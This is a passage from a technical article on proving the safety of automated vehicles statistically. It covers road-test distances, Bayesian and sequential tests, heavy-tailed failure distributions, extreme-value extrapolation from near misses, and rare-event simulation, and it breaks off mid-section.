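| 67% | 0 | 1.11 | 144,000 hours | 11 million hours |
| 95% | 0 | 3.00 | 389,000 hours | 30 million hours |
| 95% | 1 | 4.74 | 617,000 hours | 47 million hours |
| 99% | 0 | 4.61 | 599,000 hours | 46 million hours |
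| 99% | 1 | 6.64 | 863,000 hours | 66 million hours |

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, but its example uses 67%. At that level, a vehicle exactly at the limit passes one time in three. Raising the confidence level from 67% to 99% multiplies the required test distance by 4.61 / 1.11, or about 4.2. Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6, which is −ln(0.01) and would be the correct ratio only if the starting level were 63%.

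The developer has to choose the permitted number of failures before the test begins. A vehicle that has one failure in a zero-failure test does not pass. If the developer then extends the test to the length required when one failure is permitted, a vehicle exactly at the limit has a 7.6% probability of passing instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that probability.

The zero-failure test protects the public from unsafe vehicles, but it also rejects many that are safe enough. At 95% confidence, a vehicle that is twice as safe as required still fails it 78% of the time, and one that is ten times as safe fails 26% of the time. A vehicle has to be 58 times as safe as required to have a 95% chance of passing.

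All these figures hold only if the test resembles later use. Betschinske and colleagues stress that a test distance supports the acceptance criterion only if the routes sufficiently cover the relevant situations, both known and unknown. For example, 389,000 hours of summer driving are not enough if the ODD includes snow.

### What road tests would take

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, calculates test distances using benchmarks for the whole United States. The benchmarks are the 2013 rates for human drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

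| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, without a single failure | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a vehicle 20% better than humans is better, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

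A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The 11-billion-mile distance is so long because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. If the vehicle is only 5% better than human drivers, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

Even these distances are too short, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known. But people do not report all crashes and injuries, and human driving keeps changing. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

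When the report came out, no known fleet had as many as 100 vehicles. A fleet of 2,000 would cover 275 million miles in under eight months, but a fleet that large is usually already carrying passengers, so the developer gets the evidence after deciding to release the vehicle. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release, and that only crash rates seem possible to assess this way. A developer who measures the crash rate still needs the severity step described earlier to estimate deaths.

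Aviation engineers reached this limit decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour ultrareliability. The rate in the EU footnote is exactly at this threshold, and the limit of 10⁻⁹ that Mobileye's founders set for sensing mistakes is far below it.

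Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that dependability requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, more often because nobody can show that the software meets them than because it cannot meet them. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest.

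### Splitting the claim into parts

If testing the whole claim would take too much driving, a developer can try to prove its parts separately. In the earlier example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, limits of 0.01 objects per kilometre and one miss in 1,000 objects together limited collisions to one in 100,000 km.

Each part has its own uncertainty. If the limit on objects is wrong with a probability of at most α₁ and the limit on misses with a probability of at most α₂, the combined claim has a confidence of at least

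1 − (α₁ + α₂)

For 95% confidence overall, the developer could use 99% confidence for the objects and 96% for the misses. If the two data sets are independent, the overall error probability is α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, which is only slightly smaller than α₁ + α₂.

A direct test of the combined claim takes 3.0 × 100,000 = 300,000 km without a collision. To show a miss rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence, the vehicle has to detect about 3,000 objects in a row. On a road with one object per 100 km, 3,000 encounters also take 300,000 km. The two distances are the same for any choice of limits. If p is the limit on the miss rate and r the limit on objects per kilometre,

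distance = (−ln(α) / p) / r = −ln(α) / (p × r)

and p × r is the accepted collision rate. In practice, the split test is slightly longer, because at 96% confidence the developer needs 3,200 clean encounters, and the count of objects needs data too.

The difference can be larger when the test allows for some misses. In another example, Vaicenavicius and colleagues aim to show at 90% confidence that a vehicle has at most one collision in a million kilometres, with limits of 0.001 for both the miss rate and the objects per kilometre. If both true values are half their limits, the developer needs 15,922 encounters and a survey of 26,498 km of road to have an 80% chance of proving each limit. They consider this manageable in practice, but at the true rate of one object in 2,000 km, a vehicle would have to drive about 32 million km to meet 15,922 objects. A direct test that permits two collisions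 would need 5.3 million km for the same confidence and at least the same chance of success.

Splitting therefore saves driving only if the developer can collect encounters faster than they occur on the road, or already has some of the data. On a test track with one object a minute, 3,000 encounters take 50 hours. Public statistics may already cover the number of objects on the road. A developer who uses a track must also show that the staged objects match those on real roads. If 1% of real objects are of a kind missing from the track, and the detector misses all of them, the true miss rate is at least 1%, ten times the limit.

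Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar split for unintended emergency braking. The software must first wrongly predict a collision and then decide to brake. Wrong predictions happen more often than unintended braking, so a developer can measure their rate sooner. Estimating the share of wrong predictions that lead to braking still takes many samples. The researchers propose running the new software on recordings from earlier vehicles, but only if the developer can show that wrong predictions have the same distribution in the old recordings as in the new vehicle. They know of no established way to correct the result if the distributions differ.

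### Why frames do not count in full

At 36,000 frames an hour, perception data look plentiful, but the zero-failure rule counts independent trials. Survey statisticians, who face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, correct for it with the design effect:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number in each group and ρ the correlation between two frames of the same group. For 100,000 frames in groups of 50, with each group showing one object and a correlation of 0.8, the result is

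100,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.8) = 100,000 / 40.2 ≈ 2,500

The 100,000 frames show only 2,000 objects, so they provide little more evidence than 2,000 independent frames would. If the detector missed no object in any frame, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.12%. An analyst who treated the frames as independent would report 0.003%, which is 40 times too low.

The result depends heavily on the correlation. The KITTI recordings that Motro and Ghosh used contain 8,307 vehicle labels for 281 vehicles, or about 30 per vehicle. With a correlation of 0.8, these labels are equivalent to about 350 independent ones. With 0.15, the value in the earlier example of easy and hard objects, they are equivalent to about 1,600. If the detector misses nothing, the data do not show what the correlation is, and the cautious choice is to count objects rather than labels.

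Objects can also belong to larger groups, such as all those recorded on one day in the same weather and on the same streets. Suppose the 2,000 objects come from 20 days, with 100 objects each, and the correlation between two objects from the same day is 0.05. The effective sample is then 2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 340. Even a low correlation greatly reduces the effective sample when the groups are large, so recording for another 20 days would increase it far more than collecting twice as many objects from the same days.

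Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest taking one random frame from each approach to avoid dependence between frames of the same approach. Their worst-case bound uses the frame with the lowest miss rate, but nobody knows in advance which frame that is, and choosing it after looking at the results would make the bound too low. A random frame is safe because the average miss rate over all frames is never below the minimum. The choice of frame must not depend on what the sensors report. If the recorder starts only when the system estimates that an object is near, the data will leave out objects that the system never noticed.

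The design effect corrects only the uncertainty of an average miss rate and does not give the probability of a long run of misses.

### Stopping early

With the zero-failure rule, the developer looks at the result once, at the end. Sequential tests allow a decision at any time. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two failure rates, for example the accepted rate λ₀ and a rate λ₁ that is ten times lower. After k failures in T hours, the evidence for the lower rate is

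L = (λ₁ / λ₀)^k × e^((λ₀ − λ₁) × T)

The vehicle passes when L rises to (1 − β) / α and fails when L drops to β / (1 − α), where β is the probability of failing a vehicle that has the lower rate. The test continues while L is between the two values.

For the German baseline with α = 5% and β = 20%, a vehicle without a failure passes after 400,000 hours, slightly later than under the zero-failure rule. Each failure adds 333,000 hours to the time needed to pass. A first failure within about 108,000 hours ends the test with a rejection.

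Betschinske and colleagues explain that the advantage of a sequential test is that one unlucky failure need not force the developer to start over. They see little potential for a shorter minimum distance. They calculate that, at 99% confidence, a sequential test can be shorter than the zero-failure test only if it rejects good vehicles more than about 92% of the time. This figure assumes that the test cannot end before the first failure. If it can, the test is shorter only if it rejects good vehicles more often than the zero-failure test does. The zero-failure test has a 37% chance of rejecting a vehicle that is ten times better than required.

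The two rates that the test compares must also both be at least as strict as the acceptance criterion, or the test no longer limits the chance that an unacceptable vehicle passes. Betschinske and colleagues found a published proposal for driver-assistance systems that compares the acceptable rate with a worse one. This shortens the test distance but does not limit that chance.

### Using what is already known

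Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test. The assessor then uses the test results to update the prior to a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the rate is below the limit.

The prior alone can change the length of the test. With a uniform prior, which gives every failure rate the same weight, a test without failures has to be as long as under the zero-failure rule, 3.0 / A_H for 95%. The formula in ISO 21448 comes from a Bayesian derivation. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero, so the test needs only 1.92 / A_H, or 250,000 hours instead of 389,000. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving, and recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to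 include other knowledge.

The uniform prior also shows how little a clean record proves. After T hours without a failure, the probability of another T hours without one is

∫ T × e^(−λT) × e^(−λT) dλ = 1/2

A vehicle that has just completed its 389,000 hours has an even chance of a severe crash in the next 389,000.

A developer with good earlier results will want to use them. Suppose a previous model drove 300,000 hours without a severe crash, and the assessor counts these hours in full. The new model then needs only 89,000 hours of its own to reach 95% confidence. If the earlier hours are in fact irrelevant to the new model, its 89,000 hours alone support only 50% confidence.

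Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have applied to road tests of automated vehicles, requires less of the assessor. Instead of a complete prior, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is below some low value ε. The method then uses whichever prior fits these beliefs and is least favourable to the vehicle. After a test without failures, the worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit A_H. The confidence is then

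θ × e^(−εT) / [θ × e^(−εT) + (1 − θ) × e^(−A_H × T)]

If ε is a tenth of the accepted rate and the German baseline is the limit, an assessor who is 80% sure before the test that the vehicle's rate is no higher than ε (θ = 80%) needs 225,000 hours of driving to reach 95% confidence. With θ = 50%, the assessor needs 425,000 hours, which is more than the zero-failure rule requires. With θ = 95%, no driving is needed, because the assessor already has 95% confidence before the test.

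The formula shows how much of the final confidence comes from driving and how much from prior belief. A bound calculated from perception error rates, like the one in the ISCaP case study, could be the reason for the prior belief that the failure rate is below ε. But the assessor must then judge how likely the bound's assumptions are to be true, which a feasible amount of test driving cannot settle. After a single failure, the worst case gives no confidence at all unless the assessor also sets a lower limit on the failure rate, because a nearly perfect vehicle would almost never fail.

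### What can replace road testing

Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt assessed ten ways of reducing road tests, including those above. For each, they asked whether the reduction can be calculated, what threatens its validity, what is still needed before it can be used, and how much the tester must know about the system's inner workings. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in every approach and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. The ratings, they say, are their own judgement. However, their conclusion does not favour their funder, the automotive supplier Continental, which would benefit from a finding that less driving is enough.

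Scenario-based testing, in which the vehicle handles a catalogue of situations in simulation or on a test track, has the widest support among researchers. Its results can't be converted directly into kilometres, because the developer also needs to know how often each scenario occurs in traffic and how much of that traffic the catalogue covers. The review found measures of coverage but no agreed threshold for when it is sufficient. Building the catalogue and checking its coverage also require traffic data, so Betschinske and colleagues expect scenario-based testing to still depend partly on road driving.

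Choosing difficult roads for the test could produce failures sooner, but it distorts the failure rate, and the developer has to correct for that. Leaving out conditions in which the system is inactive is harmless. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that makes this correction for road tests. They consider extreme-value analysis more promising. It estimates the frequency of crashes from near misses, but the estimate depends on how nearness to a crash is measured.

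### After a software update

A developer who finds a dangerous failure will often try to fix it by retraining the perception model with new examples. Retraining can change the output for any object, including objects that the old model detected reliably. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. Strictly, hours driven with the old model therefore don't count towards the new model's zero-failure test.

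Regular software updates may prevent developers from ever finishing the test of any version. With an update every six weeks, completing 389,000 hours of driving between updates takes 386 vehicles driving nonstop. Testing against the EU's rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes almost 30,000 vehicles.

Developers could try to extrapolate the improvement from one version to the next. Butler and Finelli tried this with published failure data for six programs. For one program, the probability of failure per input had fallen to 0.00077 after six corrections, and the target was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and waiting for the last to appear would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years. There is also less reason to expect a steady trend from retraining than from repairing a program line by line,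 because retraining can introduce new failures along with the improvement.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that, for most modules, a change means a direct road test has to start again, while a modular argument loses only the parts that the change affects. A new detector does not change the number of objects on the road, so the survey remains valid and the developer repeats only the 3,000 encounters. The developer could also reuse the limit on misses for another function that uses the same camera, such as adaptive cruise control.

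According to Betschinske and colleagues, developers commonly reuse stored sensor data to test new software. If the replay is valid and only software has changed, this removes the need for a separate road test each time. A new or repositioned camera requires new recordings, and old recordings gradually stop representing current traffic. Because recorded traffic can't react if the new software would have driven differently, replay is better suited to checking detections than whole drives.

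Suppose the old model met the earlier target of at most one failure in 20 million encounters, and the developer wants to show that the new model adds failures at no more than that rate. If the new model fails in none of n encounters that the old one handled, the 95% upper limit on the rate of added failures is 3 / n, so the comparison needs 60 million encounters. At 20 encounters an hour, that is 3 million hours of driving, as much as the original claim of 10⁻⁶ an hour needed. A developer who has stored all the sensor data from that driving can repeat the comparison for the cost of computing, but has to drive the distance again if only the old test result was kept.

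Reusing test recordings weakens them as evidence. Suppose a developer trains 20 unacceptable models, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer also studies the failures and retrains to remove them, the recordings become training material. The developer therefore has to keep some recordings unseen until the final test. Once the developer has used the results of that test to change the model, the next version has to be tested on new recordings.

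## Rare and unseen conditions

When a test reveals a condition that a vehicle handles badly, the developer can fix the problem. How much safer this makes the vehicle depends on how many other dangerous conditions remain. A failure distribution is heavy-tailed if much of the total risk comes from a very large number of conditions, each too rare to turn up in testing. Examples of such conditions include a lorry lying on its side across the lane and a pedestrian carrying a large mirror.

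### When repairs stop paying

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. One vehicle has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, each kind has occurred about ten times, and with luck the developer has fixed them all. The other vehicle has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only 1% of them, and after the developer fixes those, the vehicle still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

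The same comparison works in hours. A condition that causes failures at a rate r stays unseen during T hours of testing with probability e^(−rT). If the developer repairs everything the test reveals, the expected failure rate afterwards is

remaining rate = Σ_i r_i × e^(−r_i × T)

Vehicle A has 100 dangerous conditions at 10⁻⁶ an hour each, and vehicle B has 100,000 at 10⁻⁹ an hour each. Both start with a total of 10⁻⁴ failures an hour. Vehicle C has the same total, but a fifth of it comes from conditions at 10⁻⁵ an hour, a fifth from conditions at 10⁻⁶, and so on down to 10⁻⁹.

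| Hours of testing and repair | Risk left in A | Risk left in B | Risk left in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 37% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 10⁷ | 0.005% | 99.0% | 45% |
| 10⁸ | practically none | 90% | 25% |
| 10⁹ | practically none | 37% | 7% |

In the first million hours, vehicle A's developer finds about 63 conditions and vehicle B's finds about 100. B's developer makes more repairs, but they remove almost none of the risk. Bringing the total risk down to 10⁻⁶ an hour takes 4.6 million hours of testing for vehicle A and 4.6 billion for vehicle B. Vehicle C is probably the most realistic of the three. Its developer makes good progress at first, but removing each further fifth of the risk takes ten times as much driving as removing the one before.

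These figures assume that every repair works and causes no new failures. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach safety just by driving and fixing failures as they appear.

### Counting the types seen once

An analyst who wants a number for the residual term of a linking argument has to estimate the risk from conditions that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does this with a simple count:

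share of future failures that will be of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all failures observed)

This works because a recorded failure, had it come last, would have been of a new type only if that type occurs once in the whole record. The share of failures whose type occurs only once therefore indicates how often the next failure will be of a new type.

If a fleet records 200 failures of 60 types, and 30 of these types occur only once, the estimated share of future failures that will be of unseen types is 30 / 200, or 15%. If the fleet has one failure per 1,000 hours, failures of unseen types will occur about once in 6,700 hours. The method also gives the right answer for the invented vehicles. Over a million hours of recording without repairs, each vehicle is expected to have about 100 failures. Vehicle A will have about 37 types that occur once, so the estimate is 37%. In vehicle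 B, nearly every failure will be the only one of its type, so the estimate is 99.9%.

The software has to stay the same while the analyst counts failures. If the developer repairs each failure immediately, no type of failure can occur twice, and the estimate is 100% for any vehicle. As in any road test, the routes must resemble later use, and twenty failures in one snowstorm don't count as twenty independent failures.

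The result also depends on how the analyst defines a type of failure. If the analyst separates overturned lorries by colour and angle, almost every type will occur only once, whereas hardly any will if all missed vehicles form one type. A developer could get a low estimate by choosing broad types, so the definitions need to be set in advance, and each type should group failures that the same repair would fix. Most recorded failures will also be minor, and the estimate covers unseen failures of all kinds, so it can't be used as the frequency of fatal ones.

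### Collecting every scenario type

Another method counts traffic scenarios, such as a cut-in or an emergency braking, whether or not the vehicle fails in them. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use the coupon collector's problem to work out how many scenarios a developer must record before every type has probably appeared. It is the same problem as working out how many pictures of football players a child must buy before the album is likely to be full.

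The developer first sorts the recordings into types and calculates how common each one is. Nobody knows which types are missing, so the developer adds a hypothetical type with a chosen probability p_new and scales the other probabilities down so that they all still sum to 1. A program then draws scenarios at random until it has drawn every type, and repeats this many times. This gives the number of samples needed to include every type with, say, 99% probability. If the developer already has more samples than that and has found no further type, the list is treated as including every type with a probability of at least p_new.

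For a list of 45 motorway types and p_new = 0.0001, Hauer and colleagues calculate that 46,561 samples are enough at 99%. For p_new = 0.00001 the number rises to 512,982. With 50,000 samples, the developer could therefore stop for the larger probability but not for the smaller. The number of known types makes little difference, as a list of 15 types needs 45,930 samples for p_new = 0.0001. When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the others, the simulation mostly measures how long it takes to find that one type, and the zero-failure rule gives nearly the same answer:

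−ln(0.01) / 0.0001 = 46,052

Lists with many rare types behave differently. One of the city lists has 30 types, half of them with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. It requires 62,250 samples at 99%, even if the hypothetical type is as common as one in 1,000. The list supposedly comes from 50,000 samples, so the developer has to keep sampling to reach 99% but could stop at 95%, which requires 46,007.

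A heavy tail of rare types can prevent the stopping rule from ever being satisfied. If a type has occurred once in R samples, its estimated probability is 1 / R, and it takes about 4.6 × R samples to have a 99% chance of drawing it. The developer therefore can't stop until every observed type has occurred at least five times, but new types keep appearing when the tail is heavy. Merging them into an "other" category would satisfy the rule but hide the tail.

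The probabilities that such a test can rule out are also large compared with a crash target. At 20 relevant encounters an hour, a type with a probability of 0.0001 occurs once every 500 hours on average. An earlier example allowed a vehicle to fail in 5 × 10⁻⁸ of its encounters. If the vehicle always fails in the unseen type, ruling out a type with that probability takes 92 million samples, or 4.6 million hours of driving.

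Hauer and colleagues list further limits. The samples must be independent, and p_new is hard to choose in advance. Automatic sorting can produce different numbers of scenario types depending on its settings. Three of their four lists are fictional, and the fourth has only six types. They also warn that collecting more data in flat country will hardly reveal mountain scenarios.

A developer can find a gap of that kind by comparing the recordings with the ODD, without using any probabilities. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. If the ODD includes mountain roads and the database has none, the comparison shows the gap, but it can only show gaps in aspects that someone has thought to list.

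### Extrapolating from near misses

Crashes are rare, but near misses are more common. Extreme-value theory uses near misses to estimate how often crashes will happen. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, explains the idea with a sea wall. Engineers may have only ten years of water-level records but need a wall that lasts a hundred years. They fit a curve to the highest recorded levels and extend it to levels higher than any recorded.

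For a vehicle, the water level becomes a threat measure, which gives the closeness to a collision at every moment. The Brake Threat Number is the braking that the vehicle needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it can achieve. When it reaches 1, braking alone can no longer prevent the crash. The analyst takes either the highest value in each block of time or all peaks above a threshold u. For peaks above a threshold, the theory gives

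rate of exceeding x = (rate of peaks above u) × (1 + ξ(x − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far the peaks typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the probability of very high peaks falls with their height. For ξ = 0 the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

The method needs far less driving than waiting for crashes, but its result depends heavily on ξ. In an invented example, a vehicle has a peak above 0.5 every 100 km, σ is 0.05, and a collision becomes unavoidable at 1.

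| Shape ξ | Distance between collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | infinite |
| −0.05 | 105 million km |
| 0 | 2.2 million km |
| 0.05 | 330,000 km |
| 0.10 | 102,000 km |

After 100,000 km the analyst has 1,000 peaks, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.03. The analyst can therefore barely tell neighbouring rows of the table apart, although the distances in the middle three rows differ by a factor of more than 300.

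The evidence from real traffic is encouraging but limited. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* reports a 250,000 km field test in which the extrapolated collision rate was reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Humans drove the vehicles, and the test covered only rear-end collisions. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson found that the choice of threat measure significantly changes the conclusions drawn from the same data. Measuring how close a vehicle came to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable worked better than measuring how close it came to the crash itself.

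The choice of threshold also affects the result. When Åsljung fitted the curve only to the few most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly better than average. He attributes this to their training as test drivers. That is plausible, but an overly optimistic extrapolation would have produced the same result, and crash statistics for average drivers cannot show which explanation is correct.

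*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold automatically and calculates a mean time between failures, with a confidence interval, from Volvo field data. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews studies by Anis and colleagues that apply extreme value theory to recordings from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Those studies estimate the crash risk on stretches of road, not the risk that the recording vehicle itself creates.

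One way to check an extrapolation is to compare the number of severe near misses it predicts with the number observed. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this with Waymo sensor data. Its model overpredicted severe near misses and underpredicted milder ones, and some observed counts lay outside the confidence intervals. Overpredicting severe events errs on the side of caution, but it means that the curve had the wrong shape even within the range of the data.

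A more serious problem arises when crashes and near misses have different causes. Most near misses in a log come from situations that the vehicle perceived and handled late, such as a car cutting in. If the detector never reports a lorry, a threat measure that uses the vehicle's own perception stays at zero until the impact. The log contains no milder versions of such a crash from which to extrapolate.

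Suppose the curve predicts one collision in 2.2 million km. The vehicle also encounters an overturned lorry once every 200,000 km and hits half of them because it fails to detect them, which adds one collision every 400,000 km. The true rate is then one collision in about 340,000 km, more than six times the predicted rate. A test of 100,000 km has a 61% chance of including no overturned lorry. If the test does include one and the vehicle detects it, the vehicle brakes normally and the encounter adds nothing to the tail of the curve. The confidence interval does not cover this error, because it is valid only if the worst events follow the same curve as the others.

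An independent reference sensor would reveal some of these missed objects. Betschinske and colleagues caution that extreme-value analysis may not be valid if the mathematical conditions it assumes don't hold. They also found no criteria for choosing the most appropriate threat measure.

### Making rare events common in simulation

A developer doesn't have to wait for a known but rare condition to occur by chance. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that random testing goes almost entirely to safe cases. When one car follows another, for example, sudden braking is harmless at most distances and speeds and leads to a collision only near the edge of safe operation.

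*From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes a way to focus testing on rare, difficult encounters. The developer records ordinary driving, removes the uneventful stretches, and simulates the remaining encounters at a higher intensity than in real traffic. The developer then applies a statistical correction to estimate how the vehicle would perform in everyday conditions. Testing only the worst cases is simpler but can't show how safe the vehicle is expected to be, because nobody knows how often those cases occur.

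The correction is importance sampling, which an earlier section introduced for sequences of perception errors. If p(x) is the probability of a situation in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator, the estimate from n runs is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x_i) / q(x_i), summed over the runs that crash

Suppose one situation in a million leads to a crash. Ordinary random simulation needs 100 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the simulator makes crashes happen in one run out of ten, and each crash has the same weight of 1/100,000, 900 runs give the same precision, which is about 110,000 times fewer. This is an ideal case, because real weights are never all equal.

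The weights on simulated runs become very unequal when the traffic has many variables. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the root cause of the long-tail problem is the combination of rare safety-critical events with this high dimensionality. Suppose a situation has 100 independent variables, such as the acceleration of ten vehicles at ten moments, and the simulator makes each variable's value 10% more or less likely than it ideally should be. In the extreme case, the weight is wrong by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. A handful of runs can then dominate the estimate, and a developer whose sample misses them will get a value that is far too low.

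In learned adversarial testing, the software that controls the surrounding traffic is trained by trial and error to find manoeuvres that make the tested vehicle fail. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* uses a version called adaptive stress testing, which searches for failures that are likely to occur. The driverless-lorry developer Kodiak says that its internal tool, BreakPoint, searches for such cases and feeds its findings into the company's risk model. A list of failures is useful for repairs, but the developer still needs the probabilities p(x) to turn it into a crash rate.

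These probabilities come from a model of traffic, and any condition missing from that model has a p(x) of zero. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often a threat measure will cross a safety limit "under standard traffic conditions". If the simulator cannot generate an overturned lorry, running a hundred thousand times more simulations will not produce one. The developer could estimate a crash probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% even though conditions outside the model cause ten times as many crashes as those within it.

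A condition can be in the model but have the wrong weight, as can a rare sequence of perception errors. If drivers brake at full force ten times as often as the model assumes, the crashes that follow such braking get only a tenth of the weight they should.

Simulators that add errors to a true object list can't reveal that a real camera network fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume. Simulated camera images can test for this, but only with costumes that someone has modelled.

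### Is the tail really heavy?

Koopman uses invented numbers to show what would follow from a heavy tail. His slide on the subject is titled "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

We should expect many rare perception failures because common objects and conditions can combine in so many ways. Koopman's slides show a detector that missed a real cyclist, and another miss caused by a person standing next to a light pole. People and poles are both common, so the difficulty lies in the combination. If 100 kinds of object can appear against 100 kinds of background in 20 kinds of light, there are 200,000 combinations. A detector may handle nearly all of them and still be weak on thousands that no ordinary test will cover.

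Tech Brew (2026) wrote in February that many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's problems with school buses, involve fairly common situations rather than edge cases. Developers can find and remove the risk from such failures. But news reports don't show that rare conditions add little risk, because the most common failures are also the first to make news.

In the same article, Russell Ong of the data company iMerit said that carmakers have learned they need to be closer to 99.997% than 99.9%. His company documents and labels edge cases for its clients, so it benefits from demand for this work. Koopman still holds, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that edge cases determine how safe automated vehicles are.

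A fleet operator could test the claim with its own records by running one software version unchanged, sorting the failures into types and plotting the number of types against the number of failures. For vehicle A, the first 100 failures would include about 63 types and the first 200 about 86, so the curve would soon flatten. For vehicle B, 200 failures would include almost 200 types. News reports and recalls describe single events or defects rather than these counts, so the shape of the tail for perception failures remains an open question.

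### What could shorten it

Large fleets encounter rare conditions faster than test vehicles do. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, drives about 11 million hours a year. In that year it would find practically all the conditions that are dangerous for vehicle A, but only about 1% of those that are dangerous for vehicle B. At B's failure rate, the fleet would also have about 1,100 failures a year on public roads.

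The operator can improve on this by acting on near misses. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes an argument in which the operator monitors unusual situations closely and responds before a similar one causes a loss. Suppose a condition occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour and leads to a crash one time in a hundred. It then causes crashes at a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, but the fleet meets the condition about a hundred times for every crash, so the operator will probably notice it first as a near miss. This works only if the vehicle or its operator recognises the near miss, which is doubtful when the detector never reported the object involved.

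Koopman and colleagues add that the argument must deal with correlated activation of edge cases. For example, a new type of delivery robot might appear across a city in one week, or a storm might bring down traffic lights everywhere on the same evening. Hundreds of vehicles would encounter the condition before the operator could respond to the first near miss.

Better generalisation could help more than additional driving. Developers increasingly start from models pretrained on large, varied sets of images, most of them unrelated to driving. Such a model may recognise a lorry on its side even if no training drive contained one. Repairs may also generalise, so that examples of one overturned lorry improve the detection of many others. If each repair to vehicle B fixed 100 related conditions instead of one, a million hours of testing would remove 10% of the risk instead of 0.1%, and ten million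 hours would remove 63%.

A developer can measure part of this effect by removing whole categories of object from the training data and testing whether the model still detects them. The categories must also be absent from the pretraining images, which is hard to check when there are billions of them. A good result would apply only to the categories tested, not to objects that nobody thought to include.

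A vehicle can also request remote help when it cannot interpret a situation. Koopman's essay calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of edge cases but says the industry needs to get serious about how effective it is. The vehicle must first detect that something is wrong. A detector that reports a strange shape with low confidence can trigger a request, but if it misses the object and reports an empty road, the vehicle will not send one.

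## Checking the estimate against crashes on the road

Once a fleet is carrying passengers, an analyst can compare the predicted crash rate with real crashes. If the prediction was one severe crash per two million hours, a fleet that has driven four million hours should have had about two. The comparison is fair only if the developer recorded the prediction before release, along with the kind of crash it counts, the ODD and the software version. Otherwise, the developer can narrow the definition of a severe crash afterwards until the count fits the prediction.

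A crash rate calculated from detector errors covers only the crashes that perception errors cause, but a fleet also has crashes for other reasons. Investigators therefore have to work out which of the fleet's crashes to include in the comparison.

### Tracing a crash to perception

For this, the vehicle has to store the raw sensor data from the seconds before the crash, the detector's output with its confidence values, the tracks, the predicted paths, the plans and the commands to brakes and steering. All of it needs a common clock, and the record must include the software and map versions. People then label what was really there, or a larger model does so with the help of later frames. Investigators can work through four questions in order:

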